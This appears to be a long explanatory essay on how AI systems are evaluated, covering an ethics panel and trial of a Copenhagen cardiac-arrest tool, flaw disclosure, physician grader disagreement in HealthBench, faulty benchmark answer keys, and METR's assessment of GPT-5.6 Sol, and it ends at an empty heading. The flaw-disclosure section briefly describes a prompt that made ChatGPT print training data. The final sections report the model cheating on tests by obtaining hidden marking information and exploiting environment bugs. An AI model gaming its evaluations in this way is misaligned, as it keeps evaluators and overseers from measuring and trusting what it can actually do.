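Members then listed their concerns in their own words. Because they came from so many fields, they kept finding more, and Zicari and colleagues recall that "the challenge was to stop responding". To end the discussion, each participant described the problems on a short form and matched them to the European principles and requirements. Four working groups did this separately so that no single view could sway the whole panel. A final workshop merged their lists into ten issues and nine tensions between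 values.

One worry was that the tool had learned mostly from Danish speakers and might miss cardiac arrests when callers had an accent. The panel classified this under fairness, in the subcategory of avoiding unfair bias. The label helps people from different fields discuss the worry, but it adds no evidence about whether the tool misses these arrests.

The panel next planned to check the claims of the tool's owners, using a method adapted from aviation and nuclear engineering called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. The assessor splits a broad claim into narrower ones, then asks for evidence for each and a reason why the evidence supports it. For example, the assessor might split the claim that the tool saves lives into claims that it detects cardiac arrests dispatchers miss, that dispatchers act on its alerts, and that patients get chest compressions sooner as a result. Zicari and colleagues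 left this check to a later paper. They reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data, but they could not retrain the model or test it themselves.

The discussion included arguments for and against letting dispatchers ignore an alert. The guidelines call for human oversight, and the dispatcher is liable for the decision. But wrongly ignoring an alert is no better for the patient than abandoning a correct judgement because the tool gave no alert. Zicari and colleagues argue that letting dispatchers overrule the tool could lead to deaths, because it detects more cardiac arrests than they do. Their argument largely leaves out what would happen if dispatchers also had to obey the false alerts, which far outnumbered the correct ones.

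The data seemed to consist mostly of calls about older men, and the panel was similarly unsure whether this was a bias, since older men suffer the most cardiac arrests. It also questioned consent. The regional ethics committee had waived the need for ethical approval of the trial, and only the dispatchers had given written consent, whereas review boards in Britain and the United States commonly expect some form of community consultation or deferred consent. The panel thought the tool should very likely count as a medical device, but the tool wasn't certified as one, and the panel could only advise its owners to ask the authorities.

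The panel labelled eight of the nine tensions "true dilemmas", meaning conflicts that any AI system for the same problem would face. Some of them look more like questions that nobody had yet investigated. The first tension, for example, is about whether the tool would be more accurate alone or with a dispatcher, which an experiment could answer.

The panel also recommended showing dispatchers why the tool had raised an alert, for example by marking the words that mattered most. A year later, Amann and colleagues, many of them from the same panel, found the case for this less clear. An explanation can help a dispatcher spot a false alarm. But some experimental evidence suggests that explanations do not make people more likely to follow a system and can make its errors harder to notice, perhaps because users have more to take in. The software that produces explanations often only approximates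 the model, so it may give a reason that played no part in the result. Amann and colleagues concluded the value of explanations depends on the tool, its users and the setting.

### What the randomised trial found

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) covers calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The tool processed 169,049 calls, but a quarter of all calls went unprocessed because its servers lacked capacity. It flagged 5,847 calls as suspected arrests. For 5,242 of these, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert. They then excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had started chest compressions before phoning. That left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with a visible alert and 336 without.

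Dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests when they saw an alert and 90.5 per cent when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups. They started giving instructions for compressions in 64.8 per cent of calls with an alert and 61.9 per cent of those without, which was not a significant difference either.

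Across all the calls it processed, the tool itself detected 85.0 per cent of arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for the dispatchers. If dispatchers had seen and followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests. But more than four in five alerts were false, and following them all would have sent out 1,519 more ambulances over the 16 months, an increase of 2.7 per cent.

The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than it may appear. Blomberg and colleagues chose the size of the trial based on a ten-point gap between the tool and the dispatchers in an earlier study. But they could randomise only calls in which the tool raised an alert, and unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5 per cent of those arrests, so even a perfect result would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points. The results are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a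 gain of about seven. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without the alerts shown, and Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that the dispatchers may have learned from the alerts they saw and done better on the other calls. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The researchers did not study whether more patients survived, and told the panel that this would have required several centres or about eight years.

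### What each method could see

Several problems would not have shown up even in a larger trial of the same design. The panel learned in a workshop that the tool missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish, had a heavy dialect or were not with the patient. The published trial gives no results by language, and an average over 654 arrests can hide a serious failure for a small group. The panel also noticed that callers did not know an AI system was listening, and that ambulance crews had no regular way to tell dispatchers what they had found. An injured patient would struggle to prove that the tool was defective, because the start-up owned the details of the model.

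But discussion alone could not have established that the alerts would make so little difference. The earlier study of recordings, in which the tool beat the dispatchers, suggested that they would help more. The panel worried about the consequences of false alarms, but only the trial could measure how many extra ambulances were sent.

Neither method explained why the alerts had so little effect. The panel suggested that dispatchers might distrust the tool, tire of false alarms, or respond poorly to an alert they had helped to design. Interviews with the dispatchers, or a second trial with a different alert, could have tested these ideas. The panel later wrote in one of its recommendations that the trial "showed an important lack of trust", although the trial did not measure trust and the panel had presented this only as a hypothesis earlier in the same paper.

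### Why the judgements are hard to combine

Some of the trouble comes from vocabulary. In medicine, a tool's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it detects. Zicari and colleagues note that fewer than one in five alerts were correct, then refer to "such low sensitivity". That figure is a different measure, and the tool's sensitivity was high. Their point about tired dispatchers still holds, but a reader could conclude that the tool missed most cardiac arrests. Vetter and colleagues recommend defining ambiguous words such as "fairness" early, and asking a system's owners for precise claims that the team can check.

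Experts who use the same terms may still be answering different questions. Vetter and colleagues found that a general physician and a dermatologist can want different things from the same tool, and that how people matched a problem to the guidelines depended strongly on their background. When they assessed a tool for detecting skin cancer, two expert opinions conflicted, each supported by good arguments. A majority vote might have hidden the disagreement, but the team discussed it openly, and the tool's developers refined its main goal as a result.

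Z-Inspection's only rule for combining such judgements is discussion until people agree. Statistical measures of agreement would not help, because a cardiologist's opinion of false alarms and a lawyer's opinion of device regulation are not two measurements of the same thing. The panel's ten issues are therefore unranked, and a general worry about cyberattacks has the same standing as doubt about whether the tool does any good. Zicari and colleagues set out to ask whether the tool was trustworthy but give no overall answer. Larger panels make the problem worse. In a later project, more than 40 experts raised more than 50 issues, too many for one person to merge by hand. Vetter and colleagues now recommend teams of 10 to 20.

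The people a system affects are especially hard to include. The tool's designers did not involve callers or patients, reasoning that the patients were clinically dead and the callers would not care how an alert looked to the dispatcher. But survivors, relatives and people who speak little Danish might have had useful advice on what the tool should listen for. Zicari and colleagues recommended involving future callers and patients, but could not require the emergency service to do so. They also report in one place that dispatchers helped to design the alert, and in another that dispatchers had no part in the system's design. Vetter and colleagues list representatives of affected people among the roles an assessment needs, but their sample team of 15 reserves no place for them. They say that further experiments are needed on whether and how to involve such people in a self-assessment.

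The experts are unpaid, and the Z-Inspection initiative takes no money from the owners of the systems. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it favours people whose jobs leave them time to volunteer, and volunteers may find it easier to put off the laborious checking of claims. The owners still control much of the information. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners also tended to control the account of how people would use a system, even when they had little experience of its wider effects. The method is still in use. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applies it to a tool for predicting diabetes at an early stage of design, when changes are easier to make.

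### A procedure that outsiders could repeat

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more standardised approach for trained assessors from outside the team that builds or runs a system. It sets five requirements. An assessment should examine both how people built the system and what resulted, cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, and lead to specific recommendations. The procedure should also be backed by evidence that it is usable and effective. An earlier review had found such evidence missing for about two-thirds of the tools meant to promote responsible AI.

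Their prototype starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, which helps the assessor decide whom to ask about what. It then provides a set of interview questions. The assessor uses the answers, together with data, code and documents, to score the system on a four-level grid, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and writes a report from a template. Two rows of the grid concern whether the system fits into existing work. The first covers whether the team studied how staff do the job now and won approval for any changes, and the second covers whether the system does fit. The Copenhagen tool might do well on the first, since its developers held workshops, training sessions and a month-long pilot, and less well on the second.

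The grid also includes a rule for combining judgements, which Z-Inspection lacks. Its subcategories carry equal weight, and assessors follow set rules to turn the scores into an overall grade. One grade means the assessors had too little access to judge, and it might have been the right grade for the Copenhagen tool. Equal weights make systems easier to compare, but they are hard to defend when one kind of failure kills people and another only wastes time.

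Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four employees about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already stopped using, and seven people about a system for allocating housing assistance, which a public agency was still testing. They also gave six experts in assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. They report early evidence that the procedure is sound, works in different organisations and finds problems specific to each system. They learned that the procedure has to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

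The researchers rightly call this evidence exploratory. They applied their own procedure, revised it between the two pilots, and found the experts partly through their own contacts. None of the 11 people they interviewed represented the communities affected, although the procedure lists such representatives among the people to interview. To show that the procedure improves systems, researchers would need to follow organisations for years and compare those that use it with those that don't.

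### Reports from anyone who finds a flaw

Both procedures depend on someone choosing the right people to ask. Open flaw reporting lets anyone who notices a problem report it, and the reporters need not agree with one another. The idea comes from computer security, where a person who finds a weakness tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee propose a similar arrangement for other flaws in AI systems, such as biased answers, with an independent panel to settle disputes.

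In 2023, for example, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print passages from its training data, including personal contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. Organised events can bring in many more people to report flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) describes one in which 495 hackers looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Representatives of the model's safety programme judged the reports and paid for those that showed the model's public documentation needed to change.

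Reporting a flaw can be legally risky because companies' terms of use may forbid the probing that uncovers it. Researchers risk losing their accounts or, in the United States, facing claims under computer misuse and copyright law. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues called on companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, so it would not release a dispatcher from the duty to keep emergency calls confidential. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard report form and a central body to pass reports to every company whose models might share a flaw.

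Coverage is uneven too, because reports come from people who have the time, skill and motive to look for flaws. Nobody reports when a system works, so a hundred reports may mean that a flaw is common or only that many people tested the same product. Other flaws go unreported because nobody can notice them. A caller in Copenhagen whose accent confused the tool could not have reported the failure, because she did not know the tool was listening, and the dispatcher would have seen only a screen without an alert.

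## Physicians and mathematicians as graders: expert disagreement, expert error and automated graders

The Copenhagen panel had trouble combining its members' judgements partly because a cardiologist and a lawyer were answering different questions. Experts in the same field also disagree, even when they read the same text and apply the same written criterion. OpenAI gathered a lot of evidence on this when it built HealthBench, a test of medical conversations released in May 2025.

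### How physicians graded HealthBench

According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for judging replies in 5,000 conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether the reply meets it. A reply to someone with chest pain might gain ten points for telling them to call an ambulance and lose eight for suggesting that they wait until morning. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that although physicians wrote the criteria, a single automated grader applies them. An automated grader is an AI model that scores another model's output against written criteria. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

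Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation each. Another 34, which OpenAI calls consensus criteria, apply to many conversations and cover matters such as whether the reply directs emergencies to hospital or asks for missing information. OpenAI used these 34 to compare physicians with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The verdicts came from 186 of the physicians and covered 29,511 pairings of a reply with a criterion. Nearly every pairing had exactly two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5 per cent of pairings.

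OpenAI's researchers reported that physicians agreed with one another 55 to 75 per cent of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often. A split rate of 22.5 per cent implies agreement of about 77.5 per cent, above that range, so the range probably describes a stricter measure. The comparison used only criteria shared across conversations, so neither figure covers the tens of thousands of criteria that each apply to only one conversation.

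### Agreement beyond chance

The agreement rate is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same item. It can be high even when their verdicts are only weakly related. Suppose two physicians grade the same replies, each passes 70 per cent, and they agree on 80 per cent. If each had passed replies at random at that rate, both would have passed a reply 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of the time and both would have failed it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed on 58 per cent by chance.

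Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how much of the remaining room the graders' agreement fills:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The HealthBench physicians passed 77 per cent of items, so they would agree about 65 per cent of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 77.5 per cent gives a kappa of only a little under 0.4.

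Kappa has its own weakness when nearly all replies get the same verdict, which matters for safety because harmful replies are usually rare. If two graders each pass 95 per cent of replies, they would agree on 90.5 per cent by chance. If they actually agree on 92 per cent, their kappa is only 0.16, and changing a handful of verdicts could change it a lot.

Researchers often compare an automated grader with experts using a third measure, F1. For the verdict "not met", precision is the fraction of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the physicians agree with, and recall is the fraction of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The macro-F1 averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so a grader can't score well by ignoring the rarer verdict. A grader that marked every criterion in HealthBench "met" would agree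 with the physicians 77 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, compared with 0.709 for GPT-4.1.

### Why the physicians split

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explain very little of the variation in their verdicts. The physician accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation and the criterion for 15.8 per cent, while the other 81.8 per cent depended on the particular case. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the split rate by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how contested their cases were.

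Vague wording explained little of the disagreement between graders. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that a reply "does not overstate certainty", which leaves the grader to decide how much certainty is too much. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced only slightly more disagreement than others. The wording, together with the length of the criterion and the reply, explained about 1 per cent of the disagreement.

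The clearest result was that graders disagreed about twice as often when the user had left out something relevant or phrased the question ambiguously. They split on 28.0 per cent of these cases, compared with 13.4 per cent of cases where medicine has no firm answer and 13.2 per cent of cases with no notable uncertainty. These categories came from a separate group of physicians, who had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. If a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age, one physician may picture a baby and another a ten-year-old. But two physicians who know that the evidence on a treatment is mixed can still agree that a reply describes it fairly.

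Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that test designers could reduce disagreement by filling in missing details. That seems sensible, but nobody has yet tried it on these cases, and the labels explain only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. It would also make the test less realistic, since patients do leave things out. Much of the remaining variation may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but the HealthBench data can't be used to check this because no physician graded the same case twice. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53 per cent of the time.

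When two models are compared, the scores average many thousands of verdicts, so random disagreements between graders largely cancel out. But averaging doesn't help a company that needs to know whether one particular answer about chest pain was dangerous.

### When the experts are wrong

Agreement statistics do not distinguish reasonable disagreement from error. Two physicians who disagree about whether a reply is too confident may both be reasonable, because the question has no settled answer, whereas a physician who misapplies a published guideline has made an error. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 written cases into three risk classes defined by European cardiologists. Their kappas against a reference answer ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. The clinicians also agreed only moderately with one another,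 and much of this disagreement came from clinicians choosing the wrong class.

An answer can also be wrong even though every expert who checked it accepted it. Mathematics is a good place to look for such errors, because a problem with a definite answer leaves little room for reasonable disagreement.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. OpenAI funded it and has exclusive access to part of it. When Epoch released the benchmark, it estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had a fatal ambiguity or a fault in the answer key or checking program. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). Epoch then reviewed the whole set with help from AI models, and announced in *FrontierMath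 Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid and said that people would check them.

The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the original total as 350, so the update addressed errors in 147 problems, or 42 per cent. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in the top tier and 128 of the 300 in the rest, so errors were no more common among the hardest problems. Some of these errors may have been less serious than the "fatal" ones that the May review flagged.

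Epoch reviewed every FrontierMath problem, so the 42 per cent figure covers the whole benchmark, but it does not show how often mathematicians err in general. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, so a checker who redoes the work may need as long as the author did. The faults also left one of Epoch's earlier conclusions about AI with little support. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that current models could solve at most 70 per cent of the lower-tier problems. It allowed 10 per cent for errors and concluded that about 20 per cent were probably beyond those models. The real share of faulty problems was four times that allowance.

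### Two audits of programming tests

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a bug report and the program from before the repair, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In early 2026, OpenAI's engineers returned to the set and examined the 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In about a third, the tests checked for details that were not in the task description. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`,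 so a correct repair that used another name failed.

The auditors found faults in 59.4 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems they examined, or about 82 of 138. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because they chose problems that a model kept failing, and unfair tests make failure more likely. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4 per cent of the full 500. The true share can't be much lower than that, but it could be higher, because nobody audited the other 362 in the same way. Looking only at failures also misses tests that are too easy and let wrong answers pass.

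OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running code and reading the surrounding program, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process identified 200 broken tasks. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the AI analysis, and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken overall.

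That percentage is a share of all 731 tasks, although people reviewed only the flagged ones, so it is accurate only if the other 445 are sound. The audit also casts doubt on high scores. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent on this test. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of that score must have come from broken tasks, either because the tests were too lax or because the models guessed or already knew what the tests required. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its models fail for reasons other than inability, but this finding also casts doubt on its own models' scores.

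An audit can support a claim about a whole benchmark if the auditors choose the items at random. *SALUS* (2026) did this for BIRD, a test in which models turn plain questions into database queries. It sampled 200 of the 1,534 tasks in BIRD's development set, checked that the sample had a similar mix of difficulty and subject to the full set, and reviewed each sampled task by hand. It found errors in 68 tasks, or 34 per cent. By the usual formula, the rate for the whole development set is probably between 27 and 41 per cent. BIRD's team later revised the benchmark by hand but left 47 of the 68 erroneous tasks unchanged.

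Sometimes the question and the answer key are right, but the grading program marks a correct answer wrong. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that graders had marked wrong. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6) and the key gave the equal value √6*P*/18. The grading program compared the form of the two expressions and awarded zero. On three benchmarks built from published exercises, the physicists blamed the grader or the benchmark in 148 of 152 cases and the model in four. They audited only questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, so these shares don't measure how often the graders passed a wrong answer.

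### How to build an automated grader from expert judgement

Experts are scarce, and the audits above used many hours of their time. One response is to have experts judge a few hundred cases and then train or instruct a model to imitate them. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe a detailed version of this method, which they tested on AI answers about the news. Most of the team works for the company Forum AI.

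Interviewers first show real AI answers to senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and experienced journalists. They ask what the practitioners noticed in each one, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds, rather than asking for general principles. A small group of internal experts then turns the transcripts into written standards and revises them until outside experts can apply them consistently. The organisation's own people therefore decide how to write down the senior practitioners' reasoning.

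A second pool of experts, most of whom had no part in writing the standards, then labels a set of answers. Two of them grade each answer independently. A senior expert settles any disagreement, and a larger group votes on the hardest ones. If the experts keep disagreeing about a standard, the researchers rewrite it. They require a score of at least 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that also handles more than two graders or categories.

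The researchers build the grader only after this. They send one request to a model for a simple judgement, but break a complicated one into steps and use ordinary code for anything that needs no judgement, such as adding up points. They compare the grader with the experts' labels, adjust it where agreement is lowest, and repeat. The standards stay fixed during this stage, so nobody can improve the result by changing what the labels mean. Finally, they test the grader on items they didn't use to build it, with a target F1 of 0.70.

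The first grader they tested sorts each source that an AI answer cites into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and marks outlets under state control. On about 150 new items, agreement among the experts (alpha) was 0.83 for the type of source and 0.69 for state control. The grader's F1, averaged with each category weighted by how common it is, was 0.81 for type and 0.97 for state control. When the six types count equally, the F1 for type falls to 0.75.

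Another grader decides whether an answer is politically neutral. The senior experts settled on a flowchart that starts with what the user asked. For example, if the user asks for the case for a policy, an answer that argues only for the policy counts as neutral, and a refusal does not. The experts' alpha was 0.72 and the grader's F1 was 0.86. On whether a biased answer leaned left or right, the experts' alpha was 0.65, slightly below the researchers' threshold. A planned grader for factual accuracy is not yet ready.

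Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their graders reproduce the experts' decisions about as well as the experts agree with one another. The results are encouraging but don't quite show this, because alpha and F1 are different scales. For state control, the experts' alpha was 0.69 and the grader's F1 was 0.97, but this hardly means that the grader understands state control better than the experts do. Few of the outlets were state-controlled, which lowers alpha, and the grader had the easier task of matching labels that a senior expert had already settled.

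The researchers also asked two AI coding agents to each write a grader for sources without expert guidance. At spotting bad sources, the guided grader had a kappa of 0.79 with the experts, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents' graders. This is strong evidence that the agents did not work out the experts' standards on their own. It is weaker evidence that better instructions could never close the gap, since the agents had no labelled examples and only one chance to revise. The guided grader did much less well at scoring whole answers, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' ranking.

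### What a good agreement score can hide

An automated grader that matches the experts perfectly will also match their mistakes. Where the old FrontierMath answer keys were wrong, such a grader would have marked correct answers wrong. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, a study of prescribing for kidney disease, one investigator wrote the cases, the criteria and the reference answers, then asked a colleague to apply them. The study acknowledges that their high agreement shows that people can apply the criteria consistently. This agreement can't show that the criteria are right. *GAPS* (2025) similarly criticizes HealthBench for using criteria with no formal link to medical guidelines or to the strength of the evidence behind them. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that their experts' consensus is not the same as truth, and that another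 panel might have set different standards.

Graders may also reward style, such as length. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this by adding a reworded copy of the list to answers that contained one. Two of the three grader models preferred the padded answer about nine times in ten. The third, GPT-4, did so less than one time in ten. Specific criteria should reduce this bias, because a grader checking whether a reply recommends an ambulance is less likely to be swayed by its length. But a longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion, even if a frightened patient wouldn't read to the end.

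A model used as a grader may also favour answers like its own. In the kidney study, GPT-5.4 was one of the models under test and also produced the first draft of every score. The investigator checked each score by hand, but still advised caution about GPT-5.4's perfect record on clinical reasoning. Using graders from different companies helps to expose such problems. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a GPT grader and a Claude grader agreed closely on privacy violations, with a kappa of 0.905. On invented medical facts, however, the GPT grader's kappa with physicians was 0.638 and the Claude grader's was 0.369, so close agreement on one task did not carry over to the other. Agreement between two graders also doesn't prove that both are right, since they may make the same mistakes, as the independently written programs in the aviation experiments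 did.

Unfamiliar cases are harder to test for. The grader that rejected the rope answer worked until a model wrote a correct answer in a form the grader's designers hadn't anticipated. Goldfarb and colleagues tested their graders on new items, but these were the same kinds of question as those used to build the graders. They acknowledge that each new field needs its own experts, standards and list of topics.

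An average score can also make a grader look more like the experts than it is. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with one another, and Borgohain and Mariathas argue that its score mainly reflects the limit that human disagreement sets. They may be right, but a grader that does well on contested cases and misses some obvious ones could get the same score. A grader that passes a plainly dangerous reply is more worrying than a physician who disagrees with a colleague over a borderline one. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results for contested and uncontested cases separately, which would show whether the grader misses obvious cases.

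### Checking the grader against fresh verdicts

People who favour automated graders reply that nobody has to trust them blindly. Experts can regularly grade a new sample, compare their verdicts with the machine's, and correct or retire the machine if the verdicts diverge. This takes much less expert time than grading everything. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 of Google's AI-written medical summaries against a total of 41,180 criteria. At one minute per criterion, a physician would have needed about 686 hours. At the same rate, two physicians could each check a random 200 of the verdicts in under four hours.

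*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes a check of this kind. Two physicians regraded 197 items, a third settled their disagreements, and HealthBench's automated grader matched the result on 189 of them, or 95.9 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with the grader's original macro-F1 of 0.709. The new physicians agreed with each other unusually well, with a kappa of 0.897, and the researchers had dropped five items because their criteria conflicted. The check shows that the grader can be very reliable where physicians see a clear answer.

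It matters that the verdicts are new. The researchers who graded Google's summaries also tested their grader, but against 6,200 of the original HealthBench verdicts. Such a test can show whether the grader still behaves as it did in 2025, but not whether medical advice has changed or whether the grader handles search summaries worse than the chatbot replies in HealthBench.

Small samples are also likely to miss rare mistakes. Eight errors in 197 items are compatible with a true error rate of about 2 to 8 per cent. At 4 per cent, a grader would misjudge about 12 million of the 300 million chatbot answers that would have taken physicians 12,500 working years to read. Experts could recheck the answers the grader flagged, but not all the ones it passed, and a random sample of 200 passed answers would almost certainly include none of the rare harmful ones. Testers can plant known harmful answers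 among the others and count how many the grader catches, but the result is reliable only to the extent that the planted answers resemble real ones.

New verdicts from the same kind of expert will not expose a mistake that those experts share. Someone has to compare the criteria with outside evidence, such as a clinical guideline, a proof or what later happened to patients. AI models can help with this. The review that uncovered so many faults in FrontierMath began when models flagged problems that mathematicians had already vetted. Investigators of a July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse their records. In one medical study that *Artificial Authority* describes, an automated grader flagged an answer about asthma for listing drugs that do not treat it, an error the human reviewers had missed. But on SWE-bench Pro, the engineers judged 49 more tasks broken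 than the agent-assisted review did, and they were more than twice as likely to report tests that would let an incomplete repair pass.

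## GPT-5.6 Sol: good access and no stable measurement

Evaluators of coding models leave most of the grading to software, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. This avoids many disputes between graders, such as those between physicians over whether a reply sounds too confident. However, a capable model may find a way to pass the tests without doing the task. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June 2026 when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

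OpenAI gave METR good access. It supplied the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards (METR, 2026). METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

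### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is calculated. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own trial runs.

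The model then makes six attempts at each task. METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person *t* hours. One way to write it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Here *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* = *h*. The parameter *k* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the model should succeed in 80 per cent of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of those at eight-hour tasks.

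A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model with that horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's times also come from people who are new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would probably be quicker.

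### Three results from the same runs

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In some cases, the model obtained hidden information about how a task would be marked. METR believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may partly reflect how the test was worded.

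METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. That is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

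None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as success can overestimate its ability, because finding the answer key takes different skills from doing the work. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

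A few long tasks can change the result a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40 per cent of attempts at 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50 per cent at about 10 hours. If a different scoring rule raises the 40 per cent to 70, the curve becomes flatter and crosses 50 per cent at about 91 hours. The model did the same work in both cases, and the second estimate is far longer than any task it attempted.

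METR did not consider any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. A change of scoring rule multiplied the estimate by more than 20, and the interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't reflect the possibility that the rule is wrong. The width of the interval may seem tolerable by itself, since METR had published a result for Claude Opus 4.6 with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

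### What METR could still conclude

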